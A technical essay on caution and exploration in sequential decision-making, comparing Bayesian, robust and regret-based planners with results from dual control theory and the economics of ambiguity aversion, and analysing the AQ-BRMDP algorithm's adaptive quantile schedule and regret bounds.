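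For finite sets of models, Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is one, then for some initial data the agent has a positive probability of following the decoy's policy forever. The result covers bandits and, under an extra condition on the probabilities, episodic reinforcement learning. The proven lower bound on the probability of failure can be very small, but in simple cases the actual probability is not. Suppose two actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, the better action pays 0 and the worse one pays 1. The greedy agent then never tries the better action again, because its average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0. If the agent knew that the two probabilities add up to 1, it could learn about the better action by playing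 the worse one and would eventually switch.

Even a very cautious agent can start to explore, without becoming less cautious, if the safe action gives it a little information about the kernel. Suppose that a bell rings after the safe action with probability 0.6 under the good kernel and 0.4 under the bad one, and has no other effect. An agent with α = 0.1 that starts from μ = 0.5 will probe once rings outnumber silences by six, because μ is then 0.92. If the good kernel is true, this takes 30 steps on average.

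### Counting what the agent will learn

A planner can also avoid the trap by including its future beliefs in the plan. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes the standard way to do this, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Each state in this process combines a state of the environment with a belief about the kernel, and an action can change both. The planner then works backwards through these combined states as usual.

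In Song and colleagues' example, the planner considers three such combinations. In the green state it is certain of the good kernel, so the value is 9. In the red state it is certain of the bad kernel, so the value is 5. At the start, with μ = 0.5, probing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.3 and playing safe forever is worth 5, so the planner probes.

The difference comes from the value of information, which is the improvement in expected reward from choosing with better knowledge. If the agent could learn the true kernel without probing, its expected reward would be 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.55, which is 1.55 more than it gets from playing safe. Probing reduces the reward by 0.5 if the kernel is bad, or 0.25 on average, so the net gain is 1.3.

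Some algorithms estimate this value without solving the full problem. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) raises each action's score by an upper bound on what the agent could gain in one step by learning that action's true value. It then weighs this bound against the expected loss from not taking the action that currently looks best. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, warns that looking only one step ahead can miss much of the benefit. For instance, if the agent needed two probes to get a usable answer, the first would seem worthless because it would change no decision by itself.

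*Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) notes that finding the best Bayes-adaptive policy is generally intractable, and that this policy is best on average over the agent's belief, not necessarily in the true environment. A Bayes-adaptive planner can therefore get trapped too. If it starts with μ = 0.1, probing is worth 0.1 × 8.1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.86, so it plays safe and never finds out that it was wrong. Its threshold is about 0.14, compared with 0.62 for the averaging planner that ignores learning and 0.9 for the agent with α = 0.1.

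Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show an extreme case of this problem. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some prior probability and maximises expected reward, taking the benefits of learning into account. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes the agent follow it. This prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. As long as the agent complies, this environment produces the same observations as the normal one, so its probability never falls.

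With values scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that assigns a prior probability of 91 percent to the punishing environment expects at most 0.09 from departing from the policy. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that taking future learning into account does not protect an agent from a sufficiently bad initial belief. They chose this prior to create the trap, so the theorem does not show that such traps are common. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a variant in which an agent that is part of the world it models can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it lives in a low-reward world.

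### Maximin and minimax regret

Accounting for future learning does not help a planner that judges plans only by their worst case. The following comparison is calculated from Song and colleagues' example and is not a published result. It assumes that both kernels are equally likely and that an agent that probes acts on what it learns.

| Plan | Value, good kernel | Value, bad kernel | Average value | Worst value | Largest loss against the best plan |
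|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe forever | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Probe first | 8.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A planner that averages value over the transition kernels chooses to probe. A maximin planner chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value, so it plays safe, even though it accounts for making good use of a probe's result. A minimax-regret planner measures each plan's loss against the best plan for the same kernel and minimizes the largest loss, so it probes.

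*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the last two criteria. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that they agree only in special cases, notably when the best achievable value is the same whatever the truth is. That condition fails here, because the best achievable value is 8.1 under one kernel and 5 under the other.

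Even if the maximin planner could learn the kernel without giving up any reward, its worst-case value would still be 5.0, so the information is worth nothing to it. If the information had any chance of being wrong, acting on it would lower the worst-case value, and the planner would ignore it.

Leonard Savage, quoted by Manski, called the maximin criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it can leave a decision-maker unmoved by any amount of relevant evidence. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) gives a short proof for a choice between two treatments. If treatment A has the higher guaranteed minimum, any rule that bases the choice on trial data will sometimes choose B when B is worse than that minimum, so the rule's worst case is below that of always choosing A. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that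 maximin typically leads to such "no-data rules", which keep the status quo. In common trials with balanced groups, by contrast, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did best, according to Manski.

Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 because adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the agent could take another action, worth 0 under the good kernel and 10 under the bad one. The largest regrets would then be 5 for playing safe, 5.5 for probing and 8.1 for the new action, so the planner would switch from probing to playing safe. Manski does not consider this a reason to reject the criterion, because no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax-regret choice in every case.

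Delay is a more serious problem for a learning agent. Playing safe once and then probing loses 0.31 under the good kernel and 0.45 under the bad one, so its largest loss is slightly smaller than the 0.5 from probing immediately. A planner that commits to this plan probes at the second step. But a planner that replans at every step is then in the same state with the same belief, so it chooses to wait again and never probes. Minimax regret therefore leads the agent to probe only if it sticks to its plan.

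The maximin planner rejects probing because discounting gives weight to a one-time loss. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study planners that maximise the worst-case long-run average reward, can use everything they have observed, and face a fixed transition kernel. They prove that a policy is optimal by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over all kernels in the uncertainty set. Probing qualifies in Song and colleagues' example, because the lost reward has no effect on the long-run average. But playing safe forever has the same worst-case average of 0.5 per step, so it is also optimal, and the criterion does not require the agent to learn.

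This gap affects an algorithm that Wang and Si propose for keeping early losses small. The agent follows the best policy for the worst-case kernel and starts to explore only when a statistical test finds that the data do not fit that kernel. In Song and colleagues' example, the outcomes of the safe action always fit the bad kernel, so the test would never tell the agent to explore. (The example violates one of Wang and Si's assumptions, because the agent cannot leave the final states, but the data from the safe action would be the same if it could.)

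### When a mistake is permanent

Song and colleagues' other example shows how caution can prevent a lasting loss. The agent again has a safe action that gives reward c and returns it to the start. Its only alternative is a risky action that gives no immediate reward and leads to a final state, where the agent stays. The reward in this state is 1 at every step under the good kernel and −L at every step under the bad kernel. The agent cannot find out which kernel applies before taking the risky action.

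With γ = 0.9, c = 0.3, L = 1 and a probability of 0.8 for the good kernel, playing safe is worth 3. The risky action is worth 9 under the good kernel and −9 under the bad one, or 5.4 on average, so an averaging planner takes it. If the bad kernel is true, that planner loses 3 − (−9) = 12 compared with playing safe. An agent with α of at most 0.2 scores the risky action at −9 and plays safe. It loses at most 9 − 3 = 6 compared with taking the risky action, and only if the good kernel is true.

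Song and colleagues call this danger posterior downside exposure, which is the probability that a policy loses at least some amount Λ, given the agent's current belief. They show in Proposition 2 that for any Λ above 6 and up to 12, this probability is 20 percent for the averaging planner and zero for the cautious agent.

The averaging planner's expected loss is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and the cautious agent's is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the proposition does not show that caution is better on average. Caution makes sense here for someone who would accept a likely loss of 6 to rule out a loss of 12. A minimax-regret planner makes that choice, so it plays safe here, although it favours probing in the other example. A Bayes-adaptive planner takes the risky action. Accounting for future learning does not change its choice, because the action reveals the true kernel only after the agent's last decision.

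The cautious agent is in a self-confirming trap in this example too, because its safe action reveals nothing about the kernel. The regret in Proposition 3 makes it look far worse than the gambler. That regret counts the cautious agent's loss of 6 at every step if the good kernel is true, but counts the gambler's loss of 12 only once if the bad kernel is true, because no policy can do better from the bad final state. Regret that grows in proportion to time therefore does not by itself show that an agent is too cautious.

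Wang and Si use a stricter measure, which compares the agent's rewards with the best long-run average available from its initial state. By this measure, an agent that avoids the risky action falls behind by 0.7 per step under the good kernel, and one that takes it falls behind by 1.3 per step under the bad kernel. No policy can avoid growing losses under both kernels. Wang and Si construct a problem with the same property and rule out such cases by assuming, roughly, that the agent can always return from the states it reaches.

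Many theoretical guarantees for exploration rely on an assumption of this kind. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without it. They consider agents that are certain, in every computable environment, to approach the best performance achievable from their current position. Unless such an agent reaches a point where near-maximal rewards continue forever, it has to keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove that any event, including the agent's own destruction, then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. As in Proposition 3, an agent that has ruined its prospects still counts as optimal, because it can do no better from where it is. Their alternative is to let a mentor do the exploring.

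Song and colleagues use their two examples to argue that an agent should be cautious early and explore later. But the agent has the same amount of data in both examples. It also has the same belief and the same safe income, since c = 0.3 and μ = 0.8 in both. In the first, probing can gain 5.1 and lose 0.3. In the second, the risky action can gain 6 and lose 12. The two actions are equally informative, but the probe is a good bet because it reveals the kernel while the agent can still turn back, whereas the risky action reveals it only after the agent has committed itself.

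If the agent could return to the start after one step in the bad final state, the risky action would lose about 1.5 instead of 12 and would be a reasonable experiment. An agent with α = 0.1 would still avoid it, as it avoids the probe, because its score doesn't include the value of what it would learn.

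## Caution and experimentation in control theory and economics

Leaving the value of learning out of a score was a known problem long before reinforcement learning. Control engineers encountered it around 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied controllers for systems with unknown properties. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) explain in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* that Feldbaum's controllers have a dual effect. The input changes both the system now and how accurately the controller can estimate the system later. Dual control is the problem of choosing inputs with both effects in mind.

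In a 1972 paper, Jacobs and Patchell distinguished caution from probing. Caution makes the controller's input smaller because its effect is uncertain, while probing makes the input larger because a stronger input yields more information.

### The turn-off phenomenon

Suppose a controller chooses an input u and then observes an output y = bu + e, where e is noise with variance 1. It wants the output to hit a target w. The gain b is unknown. The controller has an estimate b̂, and the variance of this estimate is p. The expected squared miss is

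(b̂u − w)² + pu² + 1

The middle term appears because the input multiplies any error in the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cautious controller:

u = (w / b̂) × b̂² / (b̂² + p)

A greedy controller would use w / b̂, which engineers call certainty equivalence. Caution multiplies that input by b̂² / (b̂² + p).

With b̂ = 1, p = 9 and a target of 1, caution reduces the input from 1 to 0.1. This is the right choice if there is only one step, since the expected squared miss is 1.9, against 10 for the full input. With more steps, however, caution also slows learning. By the standard updating rule, an input u reduces the variance from p to p / (1 + pu²). The full input would reduce it from 9 to 0.9, but the cautious input reduces it only to 8.26. The controller remains almost as uncertain as before, so it usually chooses another small input. This is the turn-off phenomenon, the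 subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

A modest probe with an input of 0.3 has an expected squared miss of 2.3, only 0.4 more than the cautious input, and it reduces the variance to about 5. That lowers the expected squared miss at the next step by about 0.2, so the probe lowers the total if this reduction lasts for more than two steps.

The cautious controller averages over its belief about b, whereas a robust planner assumes the worst case. The cautious controller's input shrinks only because the loss grows more than proportionally with the distance from the target. Like the robust planner, it does not account for future learning.

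The controller usually recovers if the gain is constant, because even small inputs slowly reduce the variance, but it may not recover if the gain drifts. For example, if the drift adds 1 to the variance between steps, the variance rises from 9 to 9.26, and the next input is even smaller as long as the estimate stays at 1. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, therefore recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant.

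The worst case is an estimate of exactly zero, when the direction of the input's effect is unknown. The cautious input is then zero, so the controller learns nothing, as in the two-model trap. Bar-Shalom and Tse included such a case among seven versions of a two-step problem, which they simulated 10,000 times for each first input. Four of the five practical rules they compared, including two that were supposed to take learning into account, gave a first input of zero and had an average cost of 24.1. The best first input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.6. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which includes an explicit probing term, gave 2.40, with a cost of 18.7.

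The other six versions are much less favourable to probing. In five of them, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. In the sixth, the best first input was 0.85, compared with 0.34 for the certainty-equivalent one, because the cost function ignored the state after the first step and a strong first input therefore carried little penalty. In all six, a cautious rule that ignores future learning did slightly better than Bar-Shalom and Tse's probing method. They suggest that the short horizon explains this. That seems right, since information from the first step could improve only one later decision.

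### Standard remedies

In principle, the controller could plan as a Bayes-adaptive planner does, but Wittenmark's later *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes this as computationally intractable. Many practical designs start from the cautious controller and add probing.

Ritschel lists several ways to do so. The designer can set a minimum size for the input, put a limit on the variance, or add a random signal to the input. A minimum size does not prevent turn-off, but it disturbs the system enough to produce some data when turn-off happens. Another option is to reward the controller for information. If it subtracts λ times the ratio of the old variance to the new one from its expected cost, the input in the example becomes

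u = b̂w / (b̂² + (1 − λ)p)

With λ = 0 this is the cautious controller, and with λ = 1 it is the certainty-equivalent one. When λ is above 1, the input is larger than the certainty-equivalent input, so the same variance that made the controller cautious makes it probe. The weight has to be chosen carefully, because in the example the input is 1.82 at λ = 1.05 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.11.

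Campi, Hespanha and Prandini, in *Cautious hierarchical switching control of stochastic linear systems*, adjust caution automatically. A supervisor chooses among controllers, some of which stabilise a wide range of possible systems but perform modestly, while others perform well on a narrow range. At each switching time, the supervisor draws many models from its current belief and picks the controller with the lowest average cost over them. An unstable combination of model and controller gets the maximum cost of 1. Early on, the models differ widely and a specialised controller would fail on many of them, so the supervisor tends to pick a robust one. As the belief narrows, it can move to controllers that perform better. This resembles Song and colleagues' plan to raise the quantile as learning proceeds.

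Campi and colleagues prove that the system remains stable, meaning that the long-run averages of the squared inputs and outputs stay finite. They do not prove that the supervisor finds the best controller. They show that the sampled models eventually match the real system in the kinds of situation that keep occurring, but the models may still be wrong about situations that the chosen controllers avoid. For long-run optimality, they suggest adding noise to the input, so learning in this design, too, depends on deliberate probing.

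### Ambiguity aversion and the Gittins index

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they do not. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. In one version, the share of yellow balls is either 1/4 or 5/12, with equal probability. A bet on yellow and a bet on black both win a third of the time on average, but only the odds for black are known.

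To value a bet, Battigalli and colleagues calculate its expected payoff under each model, apply a concave function φ to each result, average over the models, and then apply the inverse of φ. With φ(x) = −e^(−10x), a bet that pays 1 is worth 0.333 on black but 0.302 on yellow. If φ is linear, the decision-maker is ambiguity-neutral and averages the expected payoffs. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the value approaches the worst case among the models considered possible, so the maximin planner is the extreme case of ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion, like a low quantile, penalizes only epistemic uncertainty.

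The Gittins index measures the value of trying an option in a bandit problem. It is the sure payment per step that makes the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option, with the right to switch to the payment later. Gittins and Jones showed that an agent with discounted rewards and independent options does best by always choosing the option with the highest index.

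For example, suppose that an option either pays 1 at every step or never pays anything, with equal probability, and the agent finds out which at the first trial. With γ = 0.9, taking a sure payment g forever is worth 10g. Trying the option is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9g, because the agent loses only one step if the option is bad. The two are equal at g ≈ 0.91, which is far above the option's average payment of 0.5 because the agent can abandon the option.

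Now suppose the agent considers any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 possible and assumes the worst. The index falls to 0.53. This is still well above 0.1, so an agent that plans for the worst can experiment if it takes future learning into account and the lowest probability it considers possible is above zero. If the range includes zero, the index is zero and the agent never tries the option.

Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, proves more generally that the incentive to try an option falls with its own ambiguity and rises with the ambiguity of the other options. Risk can instead raise the incentive to try an option, as in the example, where a gamble with known odds has a higher index than a certain payment of 0.5. Li also shows that the worst-case index is at most the lowest ordinary index over the probabilities considered possible. It can be lower because the agent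 needs a single stopping rule that does well against all of them.

Li extends the Gittins–Jones theorem to this setting, but a worst-case index does not give an optimal strategy under every definition of the worst case. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, explain how it can fail when an agent solves one robust Bellman equation for all options together. The adversary can then choose the odds of one option according to the current state of the others, which makes the options dependent in a way that separate indices do not capture. Cohen and Treetanthiploet keep the index but weaken the definition of optimality. Roughly, they prove that the index strategy needs less compensation than any other to offset its extra cost. In their numerical example, this strategy is optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others.

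Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, derives an exact threshold for giving up an ambiguous option. A safe option pays r per unit of time. The other pays either a low rate L or a high rate H, and noise with standard deviation σ hides which it is. The agent also fears that the noise itself is unfavourable, which in equilibrium lowers the value of the ambiguous option by a fixed amount K per unit of time. The agent tries this option only while its probability that the rate is high exceeds

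q = (m − 1)η / (m − η)

where

η = (r − L + K) / (H − L) and m = ½ [1 + √(1 + 8dσ² / (H − L)²)]

and d is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. An agent that ignored the value of learning would use η itself as its threshold. More ambiguity aversion means a larger K, which raises η and therefore q.

In Pourbabaee's numerical example (r = 0.2, L = 0, H = 1, d = 0.9 and σ = 0.4), an ambiguity-neutral agent gives up at a probability of 0.045. With the level of ambiguity aversion in the example, K is 0.51 and the threshold rises to 0.32. If K were 0.8 or more, the agent would never try the ambiguous option, however promising it looked.

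The charge K does not shrink as the agent learns, because the ambiguity is about future noise and evidence about the payment rate does not remove it. Pourbabaee's agent is therefore more like one with a fixed uncertainty set than one whose set narrows with data.

### When ambiguity aversion increases learning

Trying an option less is not the same as wanting less information. Pourbabaee shows this by adding a free source of unambiguous news about the option. For the news quality in the numerical example, the formulas give these thresholds:

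| Agent | No outside news | Free outside news |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral (K = 0) | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity-averse (K = 0.51) | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Both agents experiment less when they get the news, because they can learn while they collect the safe payment.

Anderson (2012) separates the two motives in a laboratory experiment. The theory predicts that ambiguity-averse people have Gittins indices below the optimal level but will pay more than ambiguity-neutral people to learn an option's true average payoff. Across six two-armed bandits, participants' indices were significantly below the optimal level and their willingness to pay was significantly above it. Learning about an option by trying it means accepting its unknown odds, whereas buying the information removes the ambiguity without that exposure.

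Ambiguity aversion does not always raise the price people will pay for information, though. The effect depends on which bets are available, as a calculation with the urn and the same φ shows. If the only bets are on yellow and green, ambiguity is unavoidable, and learning the urn's composition is worth 0.083 to an ambiguity-neutral person and 0.115 to the ambiguity-averse one. If the only bets are on black and yellow, the values are 0.042 and 0.033. The ambiguity-averse person can now avoid ambiguity by betting on black, and so has less reason to pay to remove it.

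Willingness to experiment also depends on whether people can commit to acting on what they learn. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with two rounds of bets on black or yellow, in which the decision-maker can pay a small fee to see the first ball. The best plan in advance is to pay, and to bet on yellow in the second round if the first ball is yellow. But after a yellow ball, the probability that the urn is the yellow-rich one is only 5/8, and an ambiguity-averse person values a bet on yellow at 0.321, less than the 0.333 for black. Someone who foresees this will not pay even a tiny fee, because the information will not change the second bet. An ambiguity-neutral person would switch to yellow and would pay up to about 0.007. Battigalli and colleagues point out that Anderson's predictions assume that people can commit to a plan.

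The clearest exception to the rule that ambiguity aversion reduces experimentation comes from a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. A decision-maker has to choose between two irreversible actions and can first pay to collect evidence. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) analyses this problem for a person who considers a range of probabilities, updates each by Bayes' rule and judges every choice by the probability least favourable to it. In one of the paper's examples, a biotech executive is trying to establish that a drug works. Proof arrives at a random time if the drug works and never arrives otherwise, so the longer the search goes on without success, the less likely it is that the drug works.

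Suppose that the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that searching costs 0.1 per unit of time, where one unit is the average wait for proof if the drug works. An executive who assigns a single probability to the drug working should give up when that probability falls to 10 percent, which takes 2.2 units starting from 50 percent. Suppose instead that the executive starts with a range of 30 to 70 percent. When the executive is about to abandon the drug, the worst case is that it works, so the decision depends on the highest probability, which takes 3.0 units to fall to 10 percent. Ambiguity aversion therefore prolongs learning late in the search.

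Early in the search, the executive may have the opposite worry, that the drug does not work and the search will be a waste. An executive with this worry who foresees refusing to give up later sees that refusal as a mistake, and may stop early to prevent it if they cannot commit to a stopping time. Auster and colleagues find that this happens when ambiguity is high, and that the decision-maker then stops at random, often well before someone with a single probability would.

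Both effects require that the worse state depend on the action. A drug that works is the better state for an executive who launches it and the worse state for one who abandons it. If one state were worse whatever the decision, the ambiguity-averse person would behave exactly like someone with a single, pessimistic prior. In the one-armed bandit, a low payment rate makes the ambiguous option worse and doesn't change what the safe option pays, so the worst case is always the low rate, and ambiguity aversion discourages trying the ambiguous option.

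### Where learning comes to rest

In economics, the concept of a self-confirming equilibrium generalizes the self-confirming trap and also includes cases where the agent has found the best action. Battigalli and colleagues require that the action be the best one for the current step given the agent's belief, and that every model the belief still allows predict the same outcomes for that action as the true model does. Their predictions for other actions may differ. *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) relates this concept to the long-run behaviour of solutions to control problems.

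The 2019 paper proves that learning leads to such an equilibrium with probability 1, even if the agent cares about the future and experiments deliberately. The theorem requires that the agent foresee its own later choices and that its beliefs meet a consistency condition, which is weaker than giving the true model positive probability at the start. It does not guarantee that the final action is the best one.

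In one example, the share of yellow balls is 2/3, 1/3 or 0, and a third of the balls are again black. A mildly ambiguity-averse agent bets on yellow once and switches to black forever if it loses. If the true share is 2/3, it wrongly switches a third of the time. A sufficiently ambiguity-averse agent bets on black from the beginning, so it always misses the better bet. Battigalli and colleagues call such outcomes "certainty traps". They also prove that if an ambiguity-neutral agent with a given belief has no reason to experiment, a more cautious agent with the same belief has none either.

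Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (2015) proves that the set of equilibria can only grow as ambiguity aversion increases, provided that agents observe their own payoffs. An agent that has used a strategy for a long time knows the strategy's average payoff, so ambiguity aversion does not change its value. But more ambiguity aversion can lower the value of strategies the agent has not tried, so a familiar strategy that looked best before still looks best.

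In one of the paper's games, a player chooses between a sure payoff slightly above 1 and two guessing games against opponents from a large population. The low-stakes game pays 1 or 2, and the high-stakes game pays 0 or 4. In equilibrium, an ambiguity-neutral player always ends up in the high-stakes game, which pays 2 on average. A moderately ambiguity-averse player may instead settle on the low-stakes game, whose average payoff of 1.5 is familiar. A maximin player may never leave the sure payoff, because the worst payoffs in the two guessing games, 1 and 0, are both lower.

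The theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, not how often agents reach them. If agents observe their payoffs and learn the same things whatever they do, ambiguity aversion makes no difference, and every equilibrium strategy is a best response to how the other agents actually behave.

### From bandits to multi-step problems

The control results apply directly to problems with transitions because dual control systems already have a state that each input changes. Applying the economic results takes more care because an action in a bandit does not affect which choices the agent faces next.

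The results on self-confirming equilibrium apply to episodic tasks if the transition kernel is fixed, every episode starts afresh and the agent commits to one policy for the whole episode. The policy is then treated as a single action, and the path through the states is its outcome. Battigalli and colleagues' 2015 paper treats games with several moves in a similar way. A policy normally reveals only the transitions on its own path, so the condition that agents learn the same things whatever they do will rarely hold. The results do not cover agents that change their plans mid-episode, or a single run with irreversible mistakes.

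The Gittins index does not generally apply to Markov decision processes. It requires that options stay unchanged while the agent does something else, but in these processes an action can move the agent to a state where its other options are unavailable. Li's comparison can fail for the same reason. If two actions lead to the same ambiguous state, more ambiguity there lowers the value of both.

The prolonged learning in Wald's problem depends on how the agent represents its uncertainty. Auster and colleagues note that most earlier work on stopping under ambiguity uses rectangular sets of beliefs, for which the same belief is the worst case at every point in time. This assumption makes the problem easier to solve but rules out the change in worst case that keeps the executive searching. A robust planner with a rectangular uncertainty set also lacks this effect, so its caution will not make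 up for the exploration it suppresses.

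## Reducing caution as data accumulate

A fixed low quantile can keep an agent away from an action forever, so Song and colleagues change the quantile during learning. Their algorithm, AQ-BRMDP (adaptive quantile Bayesian risk Markov decision process), uses the quantile backup with a separate quantile for each state-action pair. The quantiles are meant to start low and rise for the pairs the agent has neglected.

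### How AQ-BRMDP works

The agent knows the rewards but has to learn the transition kernel. It represents its belief about each state-action pair as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. For each pair, the agent stores a number for every possible next state, which starts at 1 and goes up by 1 each time it observes that transition. The mean estimate of a state's probability is its number divided by the total. With six states, each has an estimated probability of 1/6 before the agent tries the action. If the action leads to the same state four times in a row, the estimate for that state rises to 5/10 and the others fall to 1/10 each.

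The tasks have no natural end, so the agent divides its experience into pseudo-episodes. After each step it continues the current pseudo-episode with probability γ and otherwise starts a new one, without resetting the environment. With γ = 0.9, a pseudo-episode lasts ten steps on average. The random length replaces discounting because a pseudo-episode includes a reward t steps ahead with probability γ^t, which makes its expected total reward equal to the discounted value.

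At the start of each pseudo-episode, the agent

1. updates its belief with all the transitions it has observed,
2. calculates a quantile for every state-action pair,
3. repeats the quantile backup until the values converge, and
4. follows the resulting policy until the next pseudo-episode.

In pseudo-episode k, the quantile for action a in state s is

α_k(s,a) = max{ 1 − δ × r_k(s,a) × g_k , α_min }, where g_k = ln(2k)/√k

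Here r_k(s,a) is the number of visits to the pair divided by the average over all pairs, with an untried pair counted as visited once. The constant δ sets the strength of caution, and α_min is a floor. The factor g_k rises from 0.69 to a peak of 1.04 in the fourth pseudo-episode, then falls slowly to 0.53 in the hundredth and 0.25 in the nine-hundredth.

If δ is large, all pairs start at the floor. A neglected pair's relative count then falls towards zero, and its quantile rises towards 1. A frequently visited pair can stay at the floor for a long time, but this hardly matters because its narrow posterior puts all its quantiles close together.

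### What the schedule does to the two examples

Song and colleagues do not apply the schedule to their two small examples, but its effect is easy to work out. Without the schedule, the agent in the first example always takes the safe action, although a harmless probe would reveal the true kernel. With it, each safe step raises the count of the safe action, so the gamble's relative count in the test states falls and its quantile rises. If the two kernels are equally likely, the agent probes once this quantile passes 0.5. With γ = 0.9, δ = 5 and two actions in each of the five states, this takes about 90 steps. Because the quantile keeps rising towards 1, the agent eventually probes however low a probability it assigns to the good kernel.

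In the second example, the same mechanism is harmful because the risky action leads to a state the agent can never leave. When the good kernel has probability 0.8, the agent avoids the risky action only while its quantile is at most 0.2. With δ = 5 and two actions in each of the three states, the quantile exceeds 0.2 after about 40 steps, and the agent takes the risky action. If the good kernel had a probability of only 0.01, the agent would still take it after about 1,400 steps, with a 99 percent chance of a permanent loss. The agent would have learned nothing by then, because taking the safe action never changes its belief. The schedule depends on visit counts and elapsed time, not on whether the agent could recover from a bad outcome.

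### Two regret bounds

Song and colleagues bound the regret of AQ-BRMDP against two benchmarks. Both bounds are Bayesian, so they hold on average over environments drawn from the prior. Regret here is the sum of the losses in value at each of T steps, and the bounds require T to be at least S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

One benchmark is the best value in the true environment. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is at most of order

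γ√(SAT × ln(e/(1 − α_min)))/(1 − γ)² + δSA√T/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³

For a fixed problem this grows as √T. The middle term is the price of early caution and is proportional to δ.

The other benchmark is the best value that a planner could obtain by its own reckoning if it used the current posterior and kept every quantile at α_min. The agent's policy gets its score in the same cautious way. The bound on this regret is of order

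γ√(SAT × ln(1/min{α_min, 1 − α_min}))/(1 − γ)² + SA/(1 − γ)³

Song and colleagues also call this robust regret, but it differs from robust regret over a fixed uncertainty set. The cautious value approaches the true value as the posterior narrows, so the benchmark addresses estimation error and does not protect against a change in the dynamics at deployment.

An agent can have low robust regret without learning anything. If it always uses α_min, it follows the benchmark policy and has zero robust regret, even if it is stuck in a trap and its true regret grows in proportion to time. The bound is useful as a limit on the performance lost to exploration, measured by the cautious planner's standard.

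The proof is a variant of the standard one for optimistic algorithms. For each state-action pair, optimism fails if the true expected next value exceeds the α-quantile. The posterior probability of this is at most 1 − α, which in this schedule is at most δ × r_k(s,a) × g_k. The relative counts average 1, so the probability of failure for at least one pair is at most δ × SA × g_k. If no pair fails, the agent's score is no lower than the best true value. Because g_k falls roughly as 1/√k, the total loss from failures grows roughly as √T. Optimism never fails against the cautious benchmark, since no quantile is below the floor.

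The average over the prior does not reflect the risk of permanent mistakes, because the prior makes all transition probabilities positive. In the environments it generates, every state can therefore be reached from every other.

### The size of δ

Song and colleagues suggest δ = 1/√(SA) to get the best rate for users who do not prioritize early robustness. In RiverSwim with six states and two actions, δ is 0.29. Every state-action pair has a relative count of 1 in the first pseudo-episode, so every quantile is 1 − 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.80, and the agent is optimistic from the start. The quantile for a pair with an average number of visits never drops below about 0.70.

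With δ = 1, the first quantile is 0.31, which is cautious. But the lower bound on the probability of optimism is then only 1 − 12 × g_k, which is negative until about pseudo-episode 15,400, or 154,000 steps at γ = 0.9. With δ = 0.29, the bound becomes positive after about 600 pseudo-episodes. The agent may well be optimistic enough before the bound becomes positive, but the lemma does not prove it.

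The experiments used a much larger δ, with a floor of 0.2, and each run lasted 4,500 steps. The last column of this table is calculated from the published settings, assuming pseudo-episodes of average length.

| Task | State-action pairs | 1/√(SA) | δ used | Expected pseudo-episodes | Steps until an untried pair's quantile passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 6 states | 12 | 0.29 | 5 | 450 | about 110 |
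| RiverSwim, 10 states | 20 | 0.22 | 10 | 450 | about 300 |
| Risky FrozenLake | 64 | 0.125 | 10 | 900 | about 600 |

At these settings the agent does start cautious, but a pair with an average number of visits stays at the floor for the whole run. At the end of a six-state run the average pair has 375 visits, and only pairs with fewer than about 117 have a quantile above 0.5. In these experiments, then, the schedule makes the agent briefly cautious about every pair and later optimistic about the pairs it has visited least, rather than moving the agent as a whole from caution to optimism.

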